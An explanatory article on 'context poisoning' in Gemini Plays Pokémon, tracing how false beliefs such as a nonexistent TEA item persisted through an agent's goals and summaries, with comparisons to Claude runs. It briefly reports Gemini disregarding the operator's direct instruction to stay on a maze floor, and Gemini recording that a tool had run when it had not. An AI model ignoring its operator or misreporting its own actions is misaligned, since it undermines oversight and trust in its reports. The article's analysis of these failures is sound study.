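# Context poisoning in Gemini Plays Pokémon: how false beliefs became lasting goals in a long-running AI agent

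## The two Pokémon Blue runs and how the agent remembered

Gemini Plays Pokémon is a project in which Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro played the 1996 Game Boy game Pokémon Blue. Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no affiliation to Google, wrote the software that connected the model to the game and streamed the play on Twitch from March 2025. The model completed the game twice that year, but it also spent long stretches pursuing goals that were impossible or irrelevant, because false statements about the game had entered its written goals and summaries and stayed there. The model's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025), calls this "context poisoning".

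### The game and the two runs

Pokémon Blue is a single-player role-playing game. The player explores a fictional region, catches creatures called Pokémon, trains them in turn-based battles, and has to beat eight gym leaders and then a final series of opponents at the Pokémon League. Much of the difficulty for a language model comes between battles. Progress often depends on finding a particular item or teaching a Pokémon a particular move. Each of these takes several steps, so an agent has to remember why it is going somewhere to get far in the game. To use the move Flash, for example, the player must catch ten Pokémon, go back to find an aide who hands over the move, and add a Pokémon that can learn it to the team.

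Run 1 began on 28 March 2025 with an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and ended on 2 May, when the agent became champion after 813 hours. During this run, Zhang built the harness, the software that supplies the model's observations, memory and tools and carries out its actions. Run 2 began on 22 May with a newer version of the model and a harness that Zhang left unchanged, and took 406.5 hours. According to the project's About page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang had first launched a second run on 17 May but reset it five days later so that viewers could watch it alongside the relaunch of Claude Plays Pokémon, a similar stream of Anthropic's model Claude.

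The second run was twice as fast even though it included the Seafoam Islands, an optional dungeon that the first run skipped and that the Gemini Team considered probably the hardest in the game. The speedup can't be credited to the finished harness alone, because the model version and the prompt also changed. The prompt in run 2 told the model to play as a newcomer to the game. When the Gemini Team compared 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same harness, the choice of model made a large difference. Luck also matters over a game this long. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs, and here there is only one with each setup.

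### One turn of play

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. Its context is all the text and images it receives when it chooses its next action. Gemini could use only this context and what it had learned in training, so it had no record of any event that the harness left out of the context.

Zhang's harness ran the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. Each turn, meaning one cycle in which the agent reads its context and outputs an action, went as follows:

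1. The harness took a screenshot and read facts about the game from the emulated console's working memory, among them the player's position, the condition of the Pokémon in the party and details of the map.
2. It laid a grid over the screenshot, to help with spatial reasoning, and sent picture and text to Gemini.
3. Gemini either answered directly or called on a specialised helper.
4. The harness picked the button presses out of the answer, carried them out, waited for the game to update, and started again.

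One action could contain several button presses, so a count of actions is not a count of presses, and other Pokémon agents count differently.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored very well on tests with real-world images, but it struggled with the raw pixels of a Game Boy screen. Zhang removed all images from the context during one part of the game, and the Gemini Team reported that the agent performed about as well without them. This informal test covered only a single stretch of play, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that the agent understood its situation mainly through text. Text is therefore the first place to look for the source of a belief that lasted for hours.

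The two helpers were further instances of Gemini 2.5 Pro with narrower instructions. The pathfinder planned routes by reasoning alone, working through a search procedure in writing and checking the resulting path against the map. It often had to reason over more than 100,000 tokens, and it found paths of up to 50 actions, or 150 in extreme cases. The boulder puzzle strategist worked on the puzzles in a cave near the end of the game, where the player has to push boulders onto switches. It tried sequences of pushes in text until it found a solution.

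### What Zhang changed during run 1

Neither helper existed when the first run started. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, a later paper that Zhang co-wrote, described how the harness grew from screenshots and buttons into a system of several agents, with a human watching the stream and rewriting the parts that failed. Gemini received the pathfinder on 14 April and with its help got through a maze in the Rocket Hideout, the base of the game's criminal gang. Zhang added the boulder strategist after the agent had solved two of the four boulder puzzles unaided and slowed down on the rest. (In the later games of the project, from August 2025, he replaced such hand-written specialists with general tools from which the model built its own.)

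Some of the changes targeted particular bad habits. Zhang edited the prompt to discourage the agent from planning routes between floors, because he had noticed it hallucinating, or producing false statements as if they were fact. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* also mentioned limits on using escape items and fixes for glitches.

Zhang said that his interventions improved the agent's general reasoning and never gave specific hints, with one exception. He told Gemini that it had to talk to a certain gang member twice to get the Lift Key, a requirement he attributed to a bug in the original game. The LessWrong post describes what looks like a second exception. When the agent was lost in the Rocket Hideout, Zhang told it outright to stay on the floor with the maze and solve it, but Gemini refused and left the floor. This is only an anecdote, but it shows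 that a correct instruction was not always enough to change the agent's plan.

For run 2, Zhang decided to intervene only if a limitation of the system left the agent permanently stuck, in which case he would fix it and restart the run.

"Please don't consider this a benchmark", Zhang wrote on the About page, since Gemini and Claude had different tools and received different information. Asked on Reddit why Gemini had got so much further than Claude, he replied, "Better framework, in my opinion." The agent's failures call for similar caution, because the harness was still changing during run 1. The memory system described next is the one Zhang arrived at, and some of its details may not have been in place when a given mistake occurred.

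### What stayed in the context

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts more than a million tokens, so Zhang could have let the record of the game pile up for a long time. He shortened it regularly to reduce the number of tokens the model had to read. (There turned out to be another argument for a short record: well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat old actions.)

The harness added each action to the context as it happened. Every 100 turns, the model wrote a summary that replaced the older messages it covered. These summaries accumulated in the context, and every 1,000 turns the system compressed them too.

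Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the agent is at turn 2,350. On this schedule, its context holds the actual record of the last 50 turns, three summaries of the 300 turns before those, and a compressed account of the first 2,000. If the model wrote at turn 150 that a guard wanted an item that does not exist, and the statement is still there, it has survived three rewritings: the summary at turn 200 and the compressions at turns 1,000 and 2,000. The messages that might have shown where the idea came from, or that it was wrong, were lost at turn 200. According to the LessWrong post in April, run 1 had taken about 68,000 actions and still had much of the game to go. At one summary per hundred actions, that would be about 680 summaries.

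The agent's goals did not depend on this cycle. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, set a single aim, to beat the game. The model also kept three main goals of its own (primary, secondary and tertiary) and several other entries for contingency plans, preparation, exploration and team composition. It could change them at any time, and it generally followed them until it did. The Gemini Team saw this as a strength, and with reason, because an agent without stable goals could not have finished the errands the game requires. The agent had no separate notebook for recording what it had checked. In June 2025, Zhang still listed written notes and better memory management as possible improvements.

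Every 25 turns, a second, separately prompted instance of the model, called Guidance Gemini, criticised the player's performance. It received the same context as the player and based its critique on the last 100 actions, and part of its job was to point out hallucinations. It also gave a suggestion of what to do next, which Zhang called a "Walkthrough". This drew on the model's knowledge of the game from its training data, which Zhang warned could often be wrong or incomplete. He had considered giving the agent a published walkthrough but decided that would be unfair.

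Guidance Gemini was limited as a fact-checker because it was the same model as the player, read the same text, and had the same knowledge of Pokémon from training. That knowledge included remakes with a different story, and one resulting mix-up sent the agent looking for the TEA, an item that Pokémon Blue does not contain. Guidance Gemini could detect when the player was walking in circles or contradicting a reading from the game. But when the summary and the training data agreed on something false, it had no obvious way to detect the error and might well repeat it in its advice.

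### Who writes each part

Some parts of the context can therefore become much less accurate than others, depending mostly on who writes them.

| Part of the context | What it holds | Who or what writes it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The aim of beating the game, conventions, general tips | Zhang | When Zhang edits it (run 1 only) |
| Game state | Position, party, surroundings | The harness, from the game's memory | Every turn |
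| Map | Explored tiles, their types, exits, number of visits | The harness, from the game's memory | As the agent explores |
| Summaries | An account of earlier play | The model | Every 100 turns, with compression every 1,000 |
| Goals | Three main goals and further plans | The model | When the model revises them |
| Critique and walkthrough | Faults in recent play, advice on what to do next | Guidance Gemini | Every 25 turns |

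The map is an example of a part that comes from the game. It covers only places the agent has explored. The harness automatically records each new tile, reads its type (water, grass, a tree that the player can cut down) from the console's memory, and counts the visits to it. Gemini can misread or ignore the map, but it can't change it, for example by adding a door. If Gemini is wrong about where it is, it still gets a fresh reading of its position on the next turn.

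No such reading corrects a goal or a summary. When the model revises one, its context already includes the old version and whatever else it has written under the same misapprehension. The game data cover the player's location and party, but not what has to happen before a guard will step aside. The agent had to work that out from what characters in the game had told it, if the conversation was still in the context or had made it into a summary, and from its own ideas about how Pokémon works. So the harness was least able to correct the agent's beliefs about what to do next, which could waste hours.

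Other developers of Pokémon agents ran into the same problem. In *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold*, a harness from a different developer, the critic first receives instructions on which sources to trust. It should practically always believe data from the game's memory, mostly distrust the model's reading of the screen, and not trust the model's own map labels. It should mostly trust knowledge of the game from training, whereas Zhang was more skeptical of Guidance Gemini's walkthroughs.

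## Context poisoning: how a false belief became a lasting goal

Partway through Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the player's way until the player buys him a drink (fresh water, soda pop or lemonade) from a vending machine. In FireRed and LeafGreen, later remakes of the game, the guard wants an item called TEA instead. Pokémon Blue contains no TEA, but at several points Gemini acted as if the remakes' rule applied. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the model spent "many, many hours" trying to find the TEA or give it to the guard.

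A belief here is a statement that the agent treats as true when it chooses its actions. The TEA belief is the best documented of Gemini's false beliefs, but the evidence about it is still limited. The Gemini Team wrote that such fixations were "not an uncommon occurrence" on the stream, but did not say how many there were, publish a full trace of the agent's context, or specify which run included the search for TEA. Run 1 is more likely, because run 2 used a new prompt meant to prevent such mix-ups.

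The Gemini Team described two other episodes more briefly. In one, a guard was blocking an entrance, and the agent planned to walk into a house and out again, hoping he would move. The team called such ideas "obviously nonsensical to a human". That seems a little harsh for a first attempt, since characters in games like this sometimes move while the player is elsewhere. The larger problem was that the agent could keep repeating an incorrect statement long after a person would have dropped it.

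In the other episode, Gemini used a "black-out" strategy, making its whole party faint on purpose instead of walking out of an area. When every Pokémon in the party faints, the game returns the player to the nearest Pokémon Center, heals the party, and takes half the player's money. Losing the money mattered because each visit to the Safari Zone, which holds two moves the player needs, costs 500 of the game's currency, and Gemini needed 17 attempts there in run 1.

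The false belief behind the black-outs is less clear. Fainting does move the player, so the agent was right about that rule, and the Gemini Team did not identify the mistake. Claude used the same trick to escape from Mt. Moon, a cave early in the game, and Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* counted it among the model's more novel solutions. Claude then plainly made an error when it deleted all its notes on the cave, falsely believing it had got through.

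### Defining context poisoning

The Gemini Team used the term "context poisoning" for an "especially egregious" form of fixation, in which misinformation about the game's state gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary. The misinformation can take a very long time to undo, and the agent may then pursue impossible or irrelevant goals. More generally, an agent's context is poisoned when false information sits in several lasting parts of it and keeps affecting the agent's behaviour.

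The team did not say outright that the TEA episodes had reached this stage. They presented the episodes as an example of fixation on a delusion, and traced such fixations to the agent's goal-setting and to Guidance Gemini, a second instance of the model that criticised the agent's play. The blogger Drew Breunig made the connection explicit in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, using TEA as his example of a hallucination that could get into the list of goals.

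A week later, in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* (June 2025), Breunig defined context poisoning more widely, as what happens when a hallucination or other error enters the context and the model keeps referring to it. Under this definition, a single copy of the error is enough, even if it is easy to remove. The programmer Simon Willison repeated this definition word for word in *How to Fix Your Context*.

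Breunig distinguished poisoning from three other problems. In context distraction, the context grows so long that the model relies on it too heavily and neglects its training. Context confusion comes from superfluous material, and context clash comes from parts of the context that contradict each other. These categories overlap. In his section on clash, Breunig discussed an experiment in which Microsoft and Salesforce researchers gave models a task in pieces. The models gave a wrong answer too early and then relied on it, which fits his definition of poisoning just as well.

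Computer security uses the term differently. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), for example, warns about untrusted text, typically planted by an attacker, that an agent stores and later acts on.

### Borderline cases

Suppose the agent describes a door where there is only a wall, walks into the wall, and drops the idea two turns later. This is a hallucination, but it isn't context poisoning under either definition, because the error did not last.

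A similar slip can last much longer. *Research Notes* describes an anonymous developer's runs of Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red, the sister version of Blue. Gemini and o3 both kept relying on clear mistakes in their own history when the screen contradicted them, while Claude was noticeably better at recognising nonsense in what it had written earlier. o3 once got the position of some Poké Balls wrong by two tiles, and the error lasted for hundreds of actions. That fits Breunig's definition, but whether it fits the Gemini Team's depends on how many parts of the context the error had reached.

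A statement can also be true when the model writes it and become false later. "The guard is blocking the way" is correct until he gets his drink. If the goals and summaries still describe him as an obstacle after that, they contain misinformation about the game's current state, which can mislead the agent as much as a hallucination would. So this should count as poisoning too, and a system that checked statements only when the model wrote them would miss it.

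The TEA belief is true of FireRed and LeafGreen but false in Blue. It may well be harder to remove than a pure invention, because it fits the game's thirsty guard and agrees with what the model learned in training.

If Guidance Gemini gives a wrong critique, the next one may correct it 25 turns later. The error becomes context poisoning in the Gemini Team's sense once the player copies it into the goals and a summary repeats it. Guidance Gemini would then see its own error among the player's goals and could easily mistake it for confirmation.

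### A false goal over a thousand turns

We can use the harness's memory schedule to work out how a belief like this could last. The hypothetical example below assumes a summary exactly every 100 turns, though Zhang described the interval as approximate and subject to change.

| Turn | What happens | What the context holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | The guard mentions that he is thirsty | The guard's own words |
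| 40 | The model writes "find the TEA for the guard" as its primary goal | The guard's words and the false goal |
| 50 and 75 | Guidance Gemini criticises recent play | The same, with advice that may repeat the goal |
| 100 | The model writes a summary, which replaces the older messages | A goal and a summary that both mention TEA, without the guard's words |
| 200 to 1,000 | The model writes nine more summaries, noting where it has looked | Up to ten summaries that mention TEA |
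| 1,000 | The system compresses the summaries | A short history in which the guard wants TEA |

Between turns 40 and 1,000, the model writes ten summaries and Guidance Gemini delivers 39 critiques, all with the false goal in the context. Only the critiques at turns 50 and 75, and perhaps the one at turn 100, come while the guard's words are still there too. The guard's words do not refute the goal, since a thirsty man might want tea, but a careful reader could notice that nobody in the game had mentioned TEA. The summary then presents the guess as a fact, and the text that would show it was a guess is no longer in the context.

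By turn 1,000, the summaries all agree, but they come from a single line at turn 40, so they are not ten separate pieces of evidence.

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, distinguishes two ways a game character's memory can fail. The memory can fail to retrieve a relevant encounter, or it can carry a false interpretation into later dialogue. In the example, the summary at turn 100 causes both problems.

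The schedule does not guarantee this outcome, because a summary could leave out the TEA, or Guidance Gemini could recall that the guard in Pokémon Blue wants a drink from a vending machine. Only a trace of the run could show how much of Gemini's actual search followed this pattern.

### Why the mistake was hard to discover

An unsuccessful search is weak evidence that an item does not exist. Let *p* be the probability the agent initially gives to the item's existence, and *f* the share of possible hiding places it has searched. If every place is equally likely and the agent never overlooks anything, the probability after finding nothing is *p*(1 − *f*) / (1 − *pf*). An initial probability of 95 percent falls to about 90 percent after the agent has searched half the places, and to about 66 percent after nine tenths.

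As far as anyone knows, Gemini did not calculate like this, but by this formula even an ideal reasoner would have kept looking for a long time. Gemini's situation was worse, because it could misread what it saw and its map covered only the places it had visited. Its system prompt also included an instruction to explore. There was nearly always somewhere else to look, and Gemini could reasonably write "not found yet" in a summary.

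Gemini did better when failure was obvious. On the Cycling Road, where a slope pushes the player south, it got stuck on a tile because the harness entered button presses too slowly. It tried walking, an escape item and the move Dig without success. After four hours it thought of the move Fly, which carries the player to a town, and got out. The agent could see whether each method moved the player, so it could rule methods out one by one. The TEA search had no such test. The quickest way to end it was to give the guard a drink from the vending machine. The agent must have done this eventually in both runs, since the game requires it.

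Guidance Gemini was supposed to notice such problems. But the same model wrote all 39 critiques in the example, so they were not independent. Whatever made it miss the error at turn 50 would probably make it miss it again at turn 75. If each critique had instead had an independent 10 percent chance of exposing the false goal, the goal would have survived all of them less than 2 percent of the time.

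*Research Notes* describes a similar critic, which ran whenever the model summarised its context. It sometimes got the player unstuck, but it occasionally repeated a hallucination from the main conversation. Its developer judged that it helped more than it hurt. The same seems true of Guidance Gemini, although nobody has published a comparison of the agent with and without it.

A checker can approve false statements even when no single step is absurd. This happened in another agent, *Sensi* (2026), which learns games one item at a time. One instance of a model described what had changed between two frames of the game, often wrongly. For example, it reported that an object had shifted right when the player had moved left. Another instance then scored the agent's understanding by checking whether its conclusions were consistent with each other, but had no way to compare them with the game.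 The false conclusions were consistent, so they received a high score, and the agent carried them into the next stage as established knowledge.

Gemini may well have known the right answer about the guard, since the drink and the TEA both appear in well-known versions of the same story. That knowledge would not necessarily have helped. In the Pokémon Red tests, all three models knew that Professor Oak first appears in the grass north of the starting town, yet they often mistook an assistant in the laboratory for him and took hundreds of actions trying to make the encounter work. The developer concluded that the models could not treat their own knowledge of the game as more credible than "random text in their context". These are informal observations from one harness. If they hold for Gemini Plays Pokémon, Gemini could get a false belief from its training and, once it had written that belief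 down, fail to use what it had learned in training to correct it.

### In what sense these were goals

Gemini's overall aim was always to beat the game, even when it was looking for the TEA, but the steps it thought necessary changed. If the guard had wanted TEA, finding some would have been sensible.

These steps still worked like goals. They stayed in the context until the model revised them, so they could outlast the reasoning that had produced them. Gemini could search for hours after a single mistake if it didn't revise the resulting step, whereas an agent that worked out its next step from scratch each time would have to keep repeating the mistake.

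The same persistence helped the agent in another run, which began with a different Pokémon. Gemini lost to Misty, a gym leader who uses Water types. It then spent more than 24 hours training a Pikachu and a Bellsprout, which have an advantage against Water types. They gained about 25 levels in total, and Gemini won the rematch. A rule that made the agent abandon any goal after ten unsuccessful hours would have stopped this training as well as the search for TEA. However, training shows progress as the Pokémon's levels rise, while a search for an item that does not exist shows none, no matter how long it lasts.

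### The prompt to play as a newcomer

For run 2, the prompt told Gemini to act as a player completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events, item locations, and where wild Pokémon appear. The Gemini Team said this was meant to reduce hallucinations that came from training and to test more cleanly whether the model could reason its way through the game.

They thought the prompt had at least partly worked, because the agent avoided multiple hallucinations from other Pokémon games in run 2. They also thought it might have kept the model from using correct knowledge and held it back in a few critical places, which they did not name. In the guard's case, a model that follows the instruction ignores the TEA, but it also ignores the drink from the vending machine and has to find the solution by exploring. Telling the model to forget only the false parts of its knowledge would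 not have worked, because it could not identify them.

The instruction also addressed only one source of false beliefs. It did not stop the model from misreading a screen or misunderstanding a conversation, and it left the memory system unchanged, so an error that reached the goals could last as long as before. Guidance Gemini may have been another gap, because its walkthroughs still drew on training data during the second run, according to *Gemini Plays Pokemon*. Whether Guidance Gemini was also told to act as a newcomer is not documented. If it was not, its walkthroughs could have included knowledge that the player was supposed to ignore.

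The much shorter second run does not show that the prompt helped, because the model version and the harness also differed. The prompt could even have slowed the agent overall, if the loss of useful knowledge outweighed the benefit of fewer hallucinations.

PC Gamer attributed the 813 hours of the first run to the agent's panic in dangerous situations and its fixation on TEA. The Gemini Team published no breakdown of the hours to support this, and said only that the TEA took "many, many hours". To measure the effect of the prompt's instruction, someone would have to run the same model in the same harness several times with it and several times without it, and count the false goals as well as the hours.

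## Looping, panic and other failures that resemble poisoning

Gemini also lost time in ways that did not depend on a false entry in its memory. To a viewer, these failures can look just like context poisoning, because the agent returns to the same place and tries the same thing without making progress. *Gemini 2.5* describes three such failures: repetition in long contexts, mazes that need a detour, and "agent panic". The best-documented loop comes from a later game, where an interface error, a false belief and a bad memory note overlapped.

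### Repeating old actions

As the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The Gemini Team called this observation anecdotal and did not say how often the agent did this. They distinguished finding information in a long text, which Gemini 2.5 Pro did very well, from the multi-step reasoning over the whole text that planning requires.

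Looping is a pattern of behaviour, while poisoning is a state of the context, so an agent can have either without the other. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so even an accurate history of forty attempts to walk through the same gap can lead an agent to try again. An agent with a false goal might never loop, for example if it searches a new town every hour.

The two problems can also make each other worse. An agent with a false goal goes back to the same guard, which adds more repetition to its history.

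The Pokémon runs can't show whether context length itself caused the failures, because an agent that has been stuck for a long time has a history that is both long and repetitive. 100,000 tokens is also not a sharp limit, since the pathfinder often reasoned over more than that and still found good routes. But the pathfinder had a single well-defined problem to solve, while the player had to decide what to do next.

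### Mazes that need a detour

Gemini had particular trouble with puzzles where the goal looks close but the way to it starts in another direction. The Gemini Team called these "topological traps". On the third basement floor of the Rocket Hideout, arrow tiles send the player sliding across the room. An item and the correct staircase lie to the south, but the player can reach them only by going the long way around. The maze on Route 13 has one correct route, through a narrow pass at the top. In Victory Road, the cave before the Pokémon League, the player must push a boulder from the upper right to a switch in the upper left and ignore the ladders, exits and other boulder puzzles to the south.

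Suppose the stairs are five tiles south of the player, behind a wall, and the real 40-tile path begins with ten steps north. After those ten steps, the stairs are 15 tiles away, so the agent seems to be going the wrong way. If it reconsiders and heads for the stairs, it ends up at the wall again. An agent that plans all 40 steps before it moves avoids this. That would explain why the pathfinder, which had to work out the whole route at once, solved the Rocket Hideout maze in one attempt. The Gemini Team added that this worked only if the context was not too long.

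In this example, the agent correctly believes that the stairs are to the south. The maze could still lead to poisoning if the agent gave up, decided that the stairs were unreachable, and wrote that in its summary.

### "Agent panic"

When the party was low on health or power points, which limit how often a Pokémon can use its moves, Gemini repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it had to heal or leave the dungeon immediately. The Gemini Team said the model simulated "panic", so the word describes the text it produced and makes no claim about feelings. Its reasoning visibly worsened during these episodes, and in some stretches it failed to use the pathfinder at all, though the tool could have planned a way out. Viewers in the Twitch chat noticed the episodes as they happened.

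Unlike context poisoning, this starts from a true belief, since the party was weak. The harness also read the party's condition from the game every turn, so the context would show when the party had healed.

It is less clear whether low health caused the worse reasoning. The Gemini Team reported only a correlation, which observers had judged by eye, and parties tend to become weak deep inside dungeons, where navigation is also hardest. To separate the effects of health and location, someone could load the same position in the emulator twice, once with a healthy party and once with a party close to fainting, and count the calls to the pathfinder in each run.

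Claude's runs of Pokémon Red suggest that a hasty escape can set an agent back. In a comment on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), a LessWrong post about those runs, one viewer called the move Dig "kryptonite" for Claude. When Claude got confused in a cave, it would use Dig to leave, which reset the puzzles, and its limited memory made them slow to solve again.

### The Power Plant loop

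In August 2025, Gemini was playing Yellow Legacy, a fan-made version of Pokémon Yellow. Zhang's harness now let the model write its own tools and keep notes in a persistent memory. Karten and colleagues report that the agent got stuck on 29 August for 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours.

The agent decided to use Fly to reach the Power Plant, which is not on the move's fixed list of destinations. While trying to select the move, it kept overshooting its target in the party menu, so it deleted an older menu tool and wrote a new one called fly_menu_navigator. It also added a note to its persistent memory to use the new tool "as intended and trust its output".

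To run the tool, Gemini had to write "tool" in the button-press part of its answer. Instead, it reasoned that it needed to scroll down the list and wrote "Down", so the harness pressed Down without running the tool. Gemini recorded that the tool had run and recommended Down, and it sent exactly the same call 842 times.

The malformed call was an interface error that kept the tool from running. It probably does not explain why the agent stayed in the menu, since pressing Down is a sensible way to read through a list. A working tool would have searched for "Power Plant", found no match, and quite possibly returned Down as well. Karten and colleagues did not print the tool's code, so the tool might instead have reported that the destination was missing.

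The agent stayed in the menu because it falsely believed that Fly could take it to the Power Plant. Given that belief, it made sense to keep scrolling.

The memory note was an instruction to trust a tool that the agent had not yet tested, so it was not false in the way a statement about the game can be. But Gemini then mistook its own button presses for the tool's output, and the note gave it a reason not to question them. This fits the wider meaning of poisoning, in which a single lasting error is enough. Karten and colleagues concluded that the agent ignored signs of trouble because it assumed the tool was working. That is plausible, but they did not replay the episode without the note.

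The agent also had to complete a regular self-assessment that covered untested assumptions and confirmation bias. About 200 turns before the end of the loop, it wrote that cycling through the menu would test whether Fly could reach the Power Plant. It added that it was "mindful of confirmation bias", and planned to use the tool again.

The test was sensible, but it should have been much quicker. The Fly menu has around a dozen destinations, so if each of the 842 presses had moved the cursor, the agent would have gone through the menu about 70 times. Karten and colleagues described the game as largely static during the loop. Many of the presses may have done nothing, or the agent may have gone around the list repeatedly without noticing.

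The loop ended when the cursor returned to Lavender Town, where it had started. Gemini concluded that it had seen every destination and that the Power Plant was not among them, so it left the menu and walked north to Route 10. Karten and colleagues place the stall on Route 4, near Cerulean City, but according to the agent's own log it was in Lavender Town. Karten and colleagues do not report that Gemini ever discovered the malformed call.

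So the agent escaped because, unlike in the hunt for the TEA, it could finish its search.

The agent created most of its new tools in the first 50 to 200 turns after it met an obstacle. When a stall lasted more than 500 turns, it stopped making tools and went back to repeating itself.

### Two Gemini models in Pokémon Crystal

Zhang later streamed a race between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which he wrote up in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. Both played Pokémon Crystal in the same harness, which made the comparison fairer than the one between the two Pokémon Blue runs. According to Karten and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro reached similar early milestones in about half as many turns and with about 60 percent fewer tokens.

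Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed most at the Olivine Lighthouse, a tower with pits in its floors. Gemini 3 Pro treated the pits as dangerous at first, but it stepped into one after running out of safer ideas and then cleared the tower. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in a loop of bad assumptions and needed 16,403 turns to get the Fog Badge. It is unclear whether that number covers only the turns it spent stuck or the whole run up to the badge.

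Gemini 3 Pro also began with a wrong assumption, but tested it once the alternatives had failed. This was only one race, so luck could have played a part, but the difference is large.

An agent can also get stuck because it lacks information. In another case from the project, the agent took days to solve a puzzle in Goldenrod City because it had skipped a conversation that contained a hint. Removing a false statement from the context would not have supplied the hint.

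### Errors of perception and errors of belief

Claude's harness did less than Gemini's to translate the screen into text, so its failures often involved vision. Claude Opus 4.5 spent weeks and just over 50,000 steps in the offices of Silph Co., a company in the game, after taking 29,000 steps to get that far. It needed the Card Key, which lay on the floor in a remote part of the building. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, the model usually failed to see items on the ground, even though the harness gave them a small text label. It was also convinced that such items were worthless. On the rare occasions when it saw the key, it ignored it, often mistaking it for an irrelevant character. One day it picked up the key for no apparent reason. Better vision would have helped, but Claude had little reason to look more closely at items it believed were worthless.

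The same model then took 112,000 steps to get through the Cinnabar Mansion, where switches open and close barriers. It couldn't work out how the switches and barriers were connected, and it kept writing wrong conclusions in its notes. This is closer to context poisoning, because later attempts started from those notes.

In Victory Road, Claude Opus 4.6 got stuck for months because it did not recognise the floor switches for the boulders. The LessWrong post attributed this to vision. A commenter disagreed, having seen the model describe the switch as an unusual tile and then dismiss it as an item or "floor decoration". I find the commenter's explanation more convincing, because the model had to see the tile to describe it as unusual.

 

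Opus 4.6 once wrote down what a switch looked like, and the note helped it with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its memory. Deleting entries is a risky way to fix context poisoning when the agent can't tell which ones are false.

For *On getting unstuck* (2026), a blogger asked Claude Opus 4.7 about its favourite moments of being stuck. The model attributed them to Claude writing down false beliefs and then acting as if they were true. This is a model's interpretation, so it is weaker evidence than a log. The post also traces Claude's version of the black-out strategy to a mistaken belief that fainting might take it somewhere other than a Pokémon Center.

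*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) describes a much simpler case. A small model running on the developer's own machine wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. It relied on this note over the live screen for more than 1,800 turns, until the developer abandoned the run. The developer then added a rule to the prompt that notes are past guesses, which the model should test again.

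With that rule in place, the much stronger Claude Fable 5 got stuck without any obvious false belief. In three attempts totalling 763 turns, it failed to cross Route 29, near the start of Pokémon Crystal. It had worked out that the player can jump down ledges but can't climb them, and it tried the gaps systematically, recording each failure and revising its plan.

### Where current models stand

Claude Opus 4.7 finally beat Pokémon Red in May 2026. It could see the switches in Victory Road, and it noticed sooner than Opus 4.5 when an approach was failing. Its harness had also gained tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots, although *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* judged that neither was decisive.

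A saved screenshot did help Opus 4.7 correct one false belief. In later games, Pokémon Centers have red roofs and shops have blue ones, so every Claude model at first mistakes the blue-roofed Pokémon Center in Cerulean City for a shop. Opus 4.7 walked past it, found the real shop, and used the saved screenshot to work out which building was the Pokémon Center.

The model's readiness to change plans could also waste time. When it had trouble in the dark Rock Tunnel, it left to get Flash, the move that lights up caves. A commenter pointed out that it didn't need the move, because the harness already marked the tiles it could walk on.

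Gemini had beaten Pokémon Blue about two months earlier with a harness comparable to Claude's. This harness had no minimap, ready-made pathfinder or boulder strategist, though the model could write its own pathfinding scripts.

Anthropic has since announced that Claude Fable 5 beat FireRed using only screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra data from the game. In the developer's independent test in July 2026, Fable 5 won the first gym badge in a Chinese translation of FireRed after 1,785 turns, and the run to that point cost $65.40. Its prompt included an instruction not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games, but it wrote down the name of an item, Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before receiving it. The developer thought this detailed knowledge explained why Fable 5 did much better in FireRed than in Crystal. If so, finishing a famous game is limited evidence that a model can recover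 from mistakes in an unfamiliar one.

In September 2026, Jev, a decision model that is not a language model, beat Pokémon Red in under a week. It picked its actions from a list of choices but still needed guidance from Claude Opus 5 to get out of dead ends, as Downing reported in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (2026).

### Which change would have ended the behaviour?

These failures call for different remedies. The table gives a best guess at whether each of three changes would have worked. Nobody tried them on these episodes.

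| Failure | Delete the false entry | Shorten the context | Fix the interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition in a long context | No, there may not be one | Probably | No |
| Detour maze | No, the goal is where the agent thinks it is | Perhaps, if the agent also plans the whole route | No |
| "Agent panic" | No, the party really is weak | Unclear | No |
| Power Plant loop | Yes, if the belief about Fly does not return | Unclear | Probably not |
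| Opus 4.5 in Silph Co. | Perhaps, if it also sees the key | Unlikely | Perhaps, with clearer labels |
| "All movement directions fail" | Probably | No, the notes would remain | No |
| Fable 5 on Route 29 | No, its notes seem to have been accurate | Unlikely | Perhaps, with a map |

Deleting an entry works only if the model doesn't write it again. In the Power Plant loop, removing the note about trusting the tool would have left the belief about Fly in place. Removing that belief as well might have helped only briefly, because the model could have made the same assumption the next time it thought about how to travel.

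An error message might have helped Gemini more than a working tool, because a report from the harness that the tool had not run would have been direct evidence against Gemini's assumption that the tool was working.

Shortening the context could have helped by removing hundreds of copies of the same call, which the agent might otherwise have continued to imitate. But it could also have removed the record of where the cursor had started, which Gemini needed in order to recognise that it had reached the end of the list.

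## Whether false content or length does the damage, and what repairs it

By the time Gemini had been stuck for a few hours, its context was usually both long and full of mistakes. It might have stayed stuck because false statements in the context led it into further errors, or because a long context weakens a model's reasoning regardless of its content. The Pokémon runs can't show which of these was responsible, but the two explanations predict different results if someone edits the context.

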